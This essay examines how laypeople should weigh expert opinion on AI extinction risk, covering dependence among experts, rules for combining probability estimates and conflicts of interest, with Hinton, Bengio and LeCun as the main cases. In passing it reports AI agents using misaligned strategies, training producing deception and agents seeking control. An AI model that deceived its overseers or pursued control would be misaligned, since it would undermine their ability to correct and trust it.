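Readers can examine some arguments without deciding how far to trust Coxon. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports one such argument from security experts, that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

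### Counting the same reasons twice

Suppose a report for ministers summarises a paper's argument that capable agents will tend to seek control, then adds that one of the paper's authors won the Turing Award. If that author believes the conclusion because of the argument, the award gives a reader who has properly assessed the argument no further reason to accept the conclusion. The same applies to a report that sets out LeCun's case for built-in objectives and then mentions his prize.

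In the monitor example, a reader who multiplies the ratio for the test result (4) by the ratio for the expert's endorsement (about 2.8) counts the same test twice and ends up at 74% instead of 50%. The higher figure would be right if the expert had seen a second, independent test, as in the last row of the table.

Hardwig observes that when a layman discovers that an expert has evidence for a claim, the case for the claim is no stronger than it was before. Hardwig infers that the expert's opinion is not evidence for the claim. That seems too strict, since the opinion can reasonably raise a layman's confidence in the claim from 20% to 42%. But it does so by indicating that evidence already exists, so a panel that has read that evidence shouldn't count the opinion as additional evidence.

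Citations can make one piece of research look like several. Hardwig observes that most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority, because the writer hasn't repeated the work behind them. If three papers repeat a finding on a famous researcher's word, a report that cites all three and the original still has only one piece of research supporting that finding.

An author's reputation can still help a panel decide which papers to read first. It can also count in the assessment if the author has unpublished data or makes a judgement that the panel can't check. In those cases the report should state what the author's reputation is supposed to add, so that readers can tell it apart from the argument.

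### Arguments that people judge by their source

People sometimes defer to an expert even when they can assess the argument themselves. Yudkowsky thinks the usual error is to give authority too much credence when one could partly evaluate the reasons. LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate in long answers is a good test, because a reader with school mathematics can see that it depends on the model never correcting itself. Hinton's comparison of humans and AI to a baby and its mother is another, since it would be no better a guide to machines if more laureates repeated it.

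Strong arguments can also lose out because of who makes them. Margaret Mitchell complained, according to TRT World, that Hinton did not speak up after Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020, even though he held a powerful position there. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models before they were in wide commercial use. Her subject was different from Hinton's, so his later fame as a critic of AI does not show whose arguments were better.

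An expert who can follow an argument may still not judge it fairly. Bengio had all the training he needed to assess colleagues' arguments about danger, but he wrote in his open letter that he had long minimised them because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

Attacks on the speaker have also become part of the public dispute. The blogger thezvi, who sides with those who warn about AI, claims in *AI #189* that opponents now mainly attack people and groups associated with AI safety, especially effective altruists. People who warn do the same when they answer LeCun by pointing to his company. Hardwig thinks such attacks matter more when a layman makes them than when a fellow expert does, because the expert can test the argument and the layman often can't. By that standard, Coxon's honesty matters a great deal to his account of what executives say in private, but it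 has no bearing on Hubinger's published reasons for fearing self-improving AI, which a competent reader can judge without knowing who wrote them.

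## Combining the opinions of a few experts who disagree

Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction and LeCun isn't worried, so the three laureates split two to one. How much weight a reader who can't judge the arguments should give that majority depends partly on the experts' independence, the degree to which one expert would depart from another's opinion if the facts were different, instead of repeating it.

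Even when experts are fully independent, a two-to-one majority is weak evidence. Suppose each of three experts answers a yes-or-no question correctly two-thirds of the time. A "yes" from one of them has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a "no" has a ratio of 1/2. The ratios for two yeses and a no multiply to 2, the same as for a single "yes". If the experts are right only 55% of the time, the combined ratio falls to about 1.2.

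### Followers who agree with a leader

Goldman argues that agreement sometimes adds nothing at all, as when a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. His proof splits the likelihood ratio for two believers, X and Y, into two factors:

ratio for both = ratio for X × [P(Y agrees | X believes it, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it, claim false)]

A blind follower agrees with X whether the claim is true or false, so the factor in brackets is 1. It is also 1 for someone who follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same for true and false claims. In the table, X's opinion has a ratio of 2 and the reader starts at 10% (the numbers are invented).

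| Who agrees with X | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio for both | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blind follower | 100% | 100% | 2 | 18% |
| A follower who sometimes strays at random | 80% | 80% | 2 | 18% |
| A colleague who checks X's reasons | 80% | 50% | 3.2 | 26% |
| An equally good, independent expert | 67% | 33% | 4 | 31% |

Expert Y's agreement with expert X is extra evidence if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistakes. Y may have run a separate experiment, or may have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections that X had missed, and found that they failed. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group of followers. Goldman wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

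Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecast. Some sensible people in Porto Alegre expect a cold day only because a local meteorologist has forecast one. They can't predict the weather themselves, but they can judge the meteorologist because they know how often the forecasts have been right. Their trust is therefore a reason for others to trust the forecast too.

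In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett answers a similar objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In his example, Chad decides that Beth is good at logic and copies her exam answer. Chad's high opinion of Beth supports the answer, but his copying adds no further support for anyone who already knew of that opinion. If Chad had been ill on the day of the exam, his trust in Beth would have supported her answer just as well.

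Coady is right that followers can supply evidence, but that evidence is about the leader. It adds little in the case of Hinton and LeCun, because anyone who has heard of their prizes already knows that other researchers think highly of them. The number of followers can also mislead. Coady discusses what economists call information cascades, in which people sensibly copy those who chose before them and so stop revealing what they know. If the first few customers pick one of two restaurants, later ones may join them despite having heard that the other is better, and the long queue then reflects only a few people's judgement.

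Barnett's own test of dependence is whether someone who knew one opinion could have predicted the other. By this test, the opinions of people who have never met can be dependent. He imagines that Dawn tells a chick's sex from its head movements, while millions of others go by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chick is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should put the chances at fifty-fifty, because the millions have all applied one method and their opinions count as one.

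Researchers who all fear extinction because they think capable agents would seek control are relying on one argument, as are researchers who all feel safe because they think language models are a dead end. People can misapply an argument, so each competent person who checks it adds a little evidence, but the hundredth adds much less than someone with a different argument would.

### How much twenty signatures are worth

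Correlation makes this more exact. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

If r = 0.5, twenty signatories of an open letter count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 people. More signatures hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

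| Correlation between errors | Three people count as | Twenty people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation has to be between experts' errors, not their opinions. Barnett points out that two experts who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time because they are both accurate. This agreement doesn't make them less independent.

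The formula is for averaging numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for other ways of combining opinions. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, suggest something similar for probabilities. A reader who thinks that five partly dependent colleagues are worth three independent ones can give each one a weight of three-fifths. The paper leaves open whether any simple formula handles correlated opinions in general.

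Nobody can measure r for forecasts of extinction, because nobody knows the errors in those forecasts. Anyone who uses the formula has to guess r, but even a low guess means that a long list of experts counts as considerably fewer independent opinions.

### How independent the three laureates are

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share a lot of history. LeCun did postdoctoral research in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, Bengio and LeCun were colleagues at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, and in 2015 the three wrote a well-known review of deep learning for *Nature*. They read the same papers, and they relied on the same few reports about the Hugging Face attack. If the whole deep-learning community has a blind spot, all three probably share it.

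LeCun shares Hinton and Bengio's background but disagrees with them on extinction, so that background doesn't dictate an answer. But this doesn't make Hinton and Bengio independent of each other, since they have co-written warnings and each knows the other's reasons well. Their reasons differ somewhat. Hinton starts from the usefulness of control to any capable agent, whereas Bengio has looked closely at how training produces deception and has designed a system without goals to avoid it. This resembles Goldman's case of a colleague who checks the leader's reasons rather than following blindly. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, which is only a guess, together they count as about 1.3 independent experts against LeCun's one.

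*Value of independence between experts* gives another reason to prefer independent experts. A group that examines a claim from a larger number of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake. A virologist or network security specialist who came to share Hinton's fear would therefore add more support to his side than another pioneer of neural networks would. Such a person would also add more support to LeCun's side than another critic of language models would.

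Barnett's test also works for one person's repeated statements. In 2023 Hinton first put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%, and he raised it a year later, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 凤凰网. Anyone who knew that could have more or less predicted the 10–20% he gave in October 2026, so a reader shouldn't count it as a new opinion. LeCun has dismissed such fears since at least 2019, so his October 2026 interview adds just as little.

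### One set of estimates, several answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of some disaster at 10%, 20% and 0.01%. The obvious way to combine the estimates is to average them, which gives about 10%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting the estimates to odds (0.111, 0.25 and 0.0001), multiplying them together and taking the cube root. This gives odds of about 0.014, or a probability of 1.4%, which is about seven times lower than the average of the same estimates.

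Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others" (a credence is a degree of belief). It treats each estimate as the result of separate evidence and multiplies the evidence. The experts need a common starting point, meaning the probability they would all have given before any of them looked at evidence of their own. For three experts the rule is

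final odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃) / (starting odds)²

| Rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.4% |
| Upco, starting from 10% | 0.02% |
| Upco, starting from 1% | 2.7% |
| Upco, starting from 0.1% | 73% |

The last row follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. Someone who starts from 0.1% and arrives at 20% must have found very strong evidence of danger, and so must someone who arrives at 10%. The third expert has moved only from 0.1% to 0.01%, which takes much weaker evidence. If the experts' evidence really is separate, the evidence of danger far outweighs the evidence of safety.

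Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the starting point with three friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If all three put the chance of sun on Saturday at 80%, they have learned nothing from each other and should stay at 80%. If the rule started from 50% instead, it would wrongly give them over 98%.

The average suits a reader who thinks that one of the experts has the right figure but has no idea which. But if he averages in one estimate at a time, the result depends on their order. Someone who starts at 2%, averages that with one expert's 10% and then averages the result with another's 20% ends up at 13%, but he would end up at 10.5% if he took the 20% first. High estimates also dominate the average. If one of three experts says 90%, it can't fall below 30%, however sure the others are that nothing will happen.

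The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks the experts are all estimating the same figure and are as likely to be ten times too high, in odds, as ten times too low. Here the low estimates dominate the result. If the third expert had said 1% instead of 0.01%, the combined figure would have been about 6%. If he had said 0.0001%, it would have been 0.3%. The average is about 10% in all three cases. An estimate of exactly zero, like the one Huang gave for AI destroying the world by 2030, reduces the geometric mean to zero whatever the other experts say.

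No rule is right for every case. The geometric mean is a poor choice for anyone who doubts that experts can tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk, and the average is a poor choice for anyone who thinks the high estimates are the careless ones. Weighting experts by their measured accuracy would help, but none of the laureates has a track record of forecasting extinction risk. Whoever publishes a combined figure should at least say how they got it.

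Hinton, Bengio and LeCun haven't all given figures, so the three estimates can't be attributed to them. NDTV reported an interview in which Hinton gave 10% for the next ten years, and 字母榜 reported his figure of 10–20% for the coming decades. Bengio gives no estimate with his recent warnings. A reader who turned LeCun's lack of worry into 0.01% would be inventing a figure, and that figure would largely determine the geometric mean.

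The estimates also need to cover the same length of time. A constant risk of 10% per decade is about 27% over thirty years, so averaging a ten-year figure with a thirty-year one combines answers to different questions.

### Experts whose evidence partly overlaps

When experts have separate evidence, the right answer can lie outside the range of their estimates. Weatherson (2021) shows this in *Mixing Expert Opinion* with an example about marbles. Carmen has an urn with 25 white marbles and 25 black ones, and she secretly marks one of them. She puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random and shows the jar to an expert, who counts seven white marbles. The marked one could be any of the ten, so the expert gives a 70% probability that it is white.

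Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a new random draw and shows the jar to another expert, who also says 70%. Someone who hears both experts should raise their estimate to about 84%, because the jar held seven white marbles after each of two separate draws. The average and the geometric mean both give 70% when everyone says 70%, so neither can produce this answer. If Carmen had shown both experts the same marbles, 70% would be correct.

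If Carmen replaces only some of the nine, the experts share part of their evidence. Weatherson found that the right answer then moves almost in a straight line from the geometric mean to the Upco figure as the independent share of the evidence grows. A good approximation is to guess that share and go that fraction of the way. If half the evidence is independent, two estimates of 70% combine to about 77%.

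Weatherson also considers a case where one expert has seen more of the marbles than the other, but the listener doesn't know which one. The listener should usually side with whoever has moved further from the starting point, because a strong opinion is a sign of strong evidence. This advice is risky to apply to estimates of the chance of extinction, because it assumes that experts are only as confident as their evidence allows, and Tetlock found that the experts journalists like best tend to be overconfident. The choice of expert also depends on the starting point. From 1%, an estimate of 0.01% has moved further (in odds) than one of 20%, but from 0.1%, the 20% estimate has moved further.

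Upco can sometimes help laypeople resolve disagreements between experts, according to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), but users have to make sure that the experts haven't already combined their views. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three people start at 50% confidence, and independent evidence moves one of them to 80% and the other two to 60%. Together their evidence supports 90%. If the two at 60% talk to each other first, both rise to 69%, and someone who then treats their new opinions as independent ends up at 95%. Similarly, if Hinton had lowered his estimate out of respect for LeCun, a reader who averaged the two men's figures would be counting LeCun's opinion twice.

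Weatherson says his approach can't yet handle experts who know each other's opinions, as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do. In models of this kind, rational people who start from the same assumptions and learn each other's probabilities must end up agreeing, but real experts often don't. He calls this the biggest open question in the area and suspects that it may be irrational to be prepared to defer to each of two experts who are known to agree to disagree.

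### What disagreement should do to the experts

Philosophers have mostly approached that problem from the experts' side. They call two people epistemic peers if they have roughly the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, and they ask what peers should do when they find that they disagree. Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, which Elga calls the equal weight view. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45, and he concludes that each should become much less sure of their own answer.

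Elga argues that two equally reliable people should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own, because denying this has an absurd result. If I can assume that you probably made the mistake whenever we disagree about a sum, I will eventually conclude that I am better than you at arithmetic, and my only evidence will be that we kept disagreeing.

Thomas Kelly thinks this leaves out the original evidence. If the correct share is $43, the friend who got $43 added the bill up properly, and the bill still supports her answer. The disagreement is new evidence, but it doesn't cancel that support. On Kelly's view, the friend who reasoned well may reasonably remain more confident than the friend who didn't, although they may find it hard to tell which of them reasoned well.

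On the equal weight view, Hinton and LeCun should move their opinions closer together if they are peers. Elga would probably say that they needn't regard each other as peers on this question. People who disagree about one large, messy issue usually also disagree about the issues around it, so each has reasons to think the other's judgement is poor. Hinton and LeCun disagree about what language models can learn, where goals come from and whether engineers will fix the safeguards in time. These disagreements may mean that neither has to move towards the other's opinion, though either could still be wrong.

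A reader who hasn't studied the evidence, by contrast, is like someone who hasn't done the sum himself and knows only that the two answers are $43 and $45. Barnett notes that both sides of the philosophical debate should accept that expert opinions count as evidence for someone who has no other. Such a reader can't use Hinton's reasons for discounting LeCun, or LeCun's for discounting Hinton, without first deciding which of them to believe. If he thinks they are equally reliable, he should give their opinions equal weight, but he still has to choose a rule for combining them.

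Kelly's view matters more to a reader who has followed some of the arguments. If he can see that one expert's argument fails, he has evidence of his own, and he shouldn't ignore it to split the difference between the experts. He should also remember that many people have wrongly concluded that an argument fails.

### How the famous few came to be famous

Suppose somebody had picked three AI researchers at random and found that two were worried about extinction and one wasn't. This would happen 44% of the time if 70% of all researchers were worried, and 19% of the time if only 30% were. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so even a random sample of three would be weak evidence about how many researchers are worried.

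Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not a fair sample of expert opinion. A committee chose them for related work on one technique, which makes them more likely to share the same errors. Journalists then choose whom to interview, and a programme that wants a debate will look for somebody who disagrees with Hinton. If LeCun had come to agree with Hinton, the producers would probably have invited another sceptic, so LeCun's appearance is no evidence of how common his opinion is. The same applies to an alarmed guest invited to debate LeCun.

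Writers can also get the majority they want by choosing which Turing Award winners to count. Among them, Hinton, Bengio and Yao have signed a warning that mentions extinction, whereas LeCun and Sutton are not alarmed. Only a survey of the wider field could show which group is more typical.

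## Financial and institutional interests as grounds for discounting

Hinton kept his shares in an AI company after he began warning about extinction. LeCun has founded an AI company, and donors who fear AI pay for Bengio's institute. Each of these is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, institutional or other stake that could bias a person's judgement on the question asked. People on both sides bring up such stakes constantly, and they use them to do one of three things:

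- Reject the claim. "LeCun runs an AI company, so AI must be dangerous" is a fallacy, and so is "Bengio's donors are frightened of AI, so AI must be harmless". Somebody's income tells a reader nothing about what AI systems will do.
- Give the testimony less weight. This is often sound. Goldman argues that a novice with excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in her rival and nothing else to go on should trust the rival more. A documented stake is also the kind of evidence that Walton's trustworthiness question requires from a critic.
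- Ask for an independent check of the argument. This is nearly always sound, and the argument may pass.

Tobacco companies are an example of an interested party with some good arguments. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen, and the companies attacked its methods. According to Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, some of their criticisms were valid. The agency revised and improved its report in response.

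### The arithmetic of a discount

Suppose an expert with no stake assesses a new AI system. There is a 90% chance she will call it safe if it is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't, so her "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 3. A second expert owns shares in the company that built it. There is a 99% chance he will call it safe if it is safe and an 80% chance if it isn't, so his "safe" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.24.

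If the shareholder says "dangerous", however, his warning is much more convincing than hers. He says this 20% of the time when the system is dangerous and 1% of the time when it is safe, a ratio of 20. Her rates are 70% and 10%, a ratio of 7.

A third expert works for a charity that raises money by warning about AI. She says "dangerous" 95% of the time if the system is dangerous and 60% of the time if it is safe. The table shows what each expert's verdict does to a reader who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. (All of these numbers are invented.)

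| Expert | Chance of danger after hearing "safe" | Chance of danger after hearing "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 8% | 64% |
| Stake in "safe" | 17% | 83% |
| Stake in "dangerous" | 3% | 28% |

The shareholder's reassurance still slightly lowers the reader's estimate of the danger. Bias can bring the likelihood ratio down to 1, at which point his reassurance is no evidence either way, but the ratio can't go lower unless he is more likely to say "safe" about dangerous systems than about safe ones. LeCun's stake can therefore be a reason to disregard his reassurance, but treating the reassurance as a warning because he has a stake is normally a fallacy.

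The ratio of 20 depends on the shareholder almost never raising a false alarm. But a warning that hurts him financially may serve him in other ways, for example if he has quarrelled with the company or would enjoy the attention. If he therefore called a safe system dangerous 5% of the time, the ratio would fall to 4, which is less than the disinterested expert's 7.

Nobody has measured these rates for Hinton or LeCun. Their testimony on extinction may also be weak evidence even before discounting. An expert who gets such questions right 55% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 before any discount for his interests, and the heaviest discount only lowers it to 1. Interests matter more when the testimony would otherwise be strong, as with OpenAI's account of what its agents did in July. The company's admission that its models used misaligned strategies deserves more weight than its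 assurances about its new safeguards.

### Who has a stake in what

| Person | Main stakes | What they would gain from people believing |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Meta until 2025, then AMI Labs | that language models are a dead end and AI needs few new rules |
| Hinton | Google until 2023, shares in Cohere | that AI products are useful and safe to buy |
| Bengio | LawZero, which depends on donations | that AI is dangerous and needs a different design |
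| Ng | an AI investment fund, AI training businesses, a seat on Amazon's board | that AI is safe to adopt quickly |
| Huang | Nvidia | that companies should keep buying AI chips |
| Amodei and Altman | Anthropic and OpenAI | that AI is very powerful and their own company is careful with it |

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory. Meta later let anyone download its Llama language models, so strict rules on releasing models would have hurt the company. LeCun's present company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It sells an alternative to language models, so it would benefit if governments decided that language models were unsafe. His stake in AMI Labs therefore gives him a reason to belittle his rivals' technology, but not obviously a reason to call it harmless, which makes his interest less simple than his critics assume.

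In 2013, Google bought a small company that Hinton had founded with two students, and he worked at Google for the next ten years. According to TRT World, he said in 2023 that he had no plans to sell his investments in Cohere, the company Aidan Gomez runs, because language models have many helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere. Those investments would probably lose value if governments acted on his gravest warnings, so in this respect he is speaking against his financial interest. It would also help to know whether he kept any Google shares.

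Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow bought in 2020. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Several of these donors worried about AI long before Bengio did, and LawZero would find it harder to raise money if they stopped.

The effect of financial interests is hardest to judge for Altman and Amodei, who have both warned about extinction and both lead companies that have been preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning might frighten investors away, or it might persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful. American law also requires companies that sell shares to describe the serious risks to their business, so lawyers may have written some of the companies' warnings to meet that requirement.

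A reader who thinks the stake is equally likely to push either way can average the shareholder's and the charity worker's rates. "Dangerous" then has a ratio of 0.575 / 0.305, or about 1.9, much closer to the charity worker's 1.6 than to the shareholder's 20. The two possible biases don't cancel out, because people with a stake in alarm say "dangerous" far more often.

In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote a paper on the risk of AI accidents. Bengio's warnings are also older than LawZero, and LeCun's dismissals are older than AMI Labs. These organisations therefore can't have caused the opinions, although they have made them harder to give up.

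### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. The same month, Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies.

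His reply counts against the claim that the industry invented the fear. In 1951, decades before there was an industry to protect, Alan Turing wrote that machines might eventually take control. But the reply doesn't show that companies aren't exploiting the fear. They could be exploiting it even if the danger is real, and a rule that helps large companies could still be the right rule.

The companies' behaviour only partly fits the charge that they want regulation to keep out small rivals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies with only that aim might have welcomed the bill, although they could have been holding out for rules that suited them better. LeCun's position is also open to the suspicion of financial interest, because Meta, his employer in 2023, stood to gain from light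 rules on models that anyone can download.

### Reputation, life's work and membership of a movement

Researchers also have stakes other than money, though money is the easiest to look up. All three laureates have spent their careers on neural networks and would presumably prefer to have given the world something good. That preference favours reassurance, and Bengio has admitted that it once influenced him. A warning from any of the three should therefore count for slightly more, and LeCun's reassurance for slightly less. But each of them is now also famous for his position on the danger, and would look foolish if that position turned out to be badly wrong.

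LeCun's complaint about people in AI safety is mostly about the effective altruism movement. According to Constantin, he said that they "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant the movement's, and that its followers inside AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia". He pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says that its staff hold a range of views.

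It is reasonable to discount the views of a movement's members somewhat. People whose friends, employers and partners all share a belief have a lot to lose by abandoning it, and their agreement with each other is weaker evidence because they aren't independent. But many joined because an argument had already convinced them, and that argument still needs an answer. LeCun himself has campaigned for years for open-source AI, a movement whose members also have friends and reputations to lose.

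A bias can also run through a whole field. Goldman notes that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. If so, a novice who consults more people from the same field will encounter the same bias. Safety researchers would benefit from exaggerating the danger, and researchers who build AI would benefit from exaggerating what it can do and how well they can control it.

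### Passive smoking and Ronald Fisher

The clearest evidence of how a financial stake affects scientific opinion comes from tobacco research. In a 1998 study, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Differences in the quality of the reviews didn't explain the gap.

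Passive smoking does cause lung cancer, so authors with industry links gave false reassurance 94% of the time, and the rest did so 13% of the time. Even if the first group always recognised something harmless, its reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of only 31 / 29, or 1.07. The corresponding maximum for the second group is 75 / 10, or 7.5.

The companies may have recruited scientists who already doubted the harm, without changing anyone's mind. Their internal documents, which lawsuits made public, show that lawyers helped choose which research to fund. Notes from an industry meeting in 1988 propose recruiting teams of scientists around the world to "keep the controversy alive". Whether the companies changed scientists' minds or selected existing doubters matters for judging whether a particular author was corrupt, but a reader should discount the reviews just as heavily in either case.

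Bero also says that public health groups tend to present risks in ways that emphasise harm, and she discloses that the American Cancer Society partly funded her work. So both sides in the argument about passive smoking had a slant, but the public health groups were still right that it is harmful.

Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) challenged the research linking smoking to lung cancer, suggesting that the same genes might make people more inclined to smoke and more likely to get the disease. In *Cancer and Smoking*, he also complained that publicity was creating "states of frantic alarm". LeCun's talk of paranoia sounds similar, but the similarity has no bearing on whether he is right.

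Anyone who knew about the consultancy had good reason to give Fisher's opinion less weight, but the consultancy didn't refute his idea about genes, which was a sensible one to test. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered that idea in 1959. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, so if a gene were the whole explanation, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried the gene, for example, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it, and nobody knew of such a gene.

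Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, judged Fisher's analysis flawed despite his invaluable contributions to statistics. Fisher was eminent in the relevant field, which makes him a more troubling example than a famous scientist who strays outside his own.

### Industry-sponsored medical trials

Tobacco is an extreme case, and medical research shows a smaller effect over a much larger body of evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined the results of 75 papers. Together, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the review, industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

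Sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Bero lists other places where bias can enter, such as the choice of question and the decision whether to publish, which a reader who inspects only the methods would miss.

Some studies have found no effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven studies of surgical research, of which five found an association between sponsorship and positive results and six didn't. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. But 32 of the 40 industry trials in that sample reached a positive conclusion, compared with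 7 of the 11 that had other declared funding. The industry rate is 1.26 times the other rate, very close to Cochrane's figure, so the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

The right discount depends on how often sponsored trials favour drugs that *don't* work, and a number like 1.34, which compares sponsored with unsponsored trials, doesn't measure that. Suppose independent trials favour a drug 70% of the time if it works and 35% of the time if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. If sponsorship multiplies both figures by 1.34, they become 94% and 47%, and the ratio is still 2, so no discount would be needed. The passive-smoking figures are more useful because we now know whether passive smoking is harmful.

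### Why disclosure is not enough

The usual remedy is to make experts declare their interests and let the audience adjust. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in experiments that Cain describes in his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In one, 147 students played a game about jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. "Estimators" saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jar closely and sent each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed high.

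| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more than twice as much. Cain suggests that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, and may also do so to offset the discount they expect. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right only because people tend to underestimate jars of coins, and the individual guesses were further off.

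A second experiment, in which 261 people gave advice on or estimated the sale prices of houses, avoided that problem. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. They inflated their suggestions by about $31,000 when their conflict was hidden and by about $52,000 when they disclosed it. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but their guesses were still no lower than when the conflict was hidden.

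Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, for instance when advisers have a reputation to protect or when the audience can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, whereas in real life most bias is unintentional and most bad advice is deniable. Advisers in the experiments often knew the narrow range in which the true value lay, so a suggestion outside it was plainly dishonest.

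Forecasts of extinction are about as deniable as advice can be, because nobody will be able to show this decade that Hinton's or LeCun's estimate falls outside the range of possible values. But unlike the students in these experiments, AI researchers argue in public with well-informed opponents, which may restrain them somewhat.

LeCun's and Amodei's companies are public knowledge, but readers who know about them may still adjust too little. In another test that Cain reports, people answered numerical questions after seeing suggested answers. Some learned that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to guess too high or too low, but the suggestions still influenced them. Readers who hear Huang's 0% or Hubinger's 10% can expect the number to influence their judgment, even if they have decided to ignore it.

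### Industry money in AI research

Computer science has nothing comparable to the Cochrane review, but some studies show how widespread the potential conflicts are. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

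These figures show how many researchers have a stake but don't measure how it affects their opinions. Measuring that would require a study like Barnes and Bero's on passive smoking, one that collects papers reaching a conclusion about a particular AI danger and compares the conclusions by source of funding. It would have to include papers funded by donors worried about AI as well as by companies. Open Philanthropy has supported both LawZero and the Forecasting Research Institute, so AI safety has its own concentration of funding.

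### A symmetry test

Discounting experts' views because of their interests is easy to abuse, since nearly everyone in the dispute has some stake and a critic can choose whose to mention. One safeguard is to write a rule that doesn't mention names or whether the expert is alarmed or reassuring, and then apply it to everyone it covers.

Discounting everyone who makes money from AI fails as a rule because it excludes Amodei, Altman and (because of Cohere) Hinton, as well as LeCun, Huang and Ng. It therefore can't be used to dismiss LeCun alone. If the rule instead covers only people whose organisations depend on the public being afraid of AI, it excludes Bengio and most of the safety charities but not the chipmakers.

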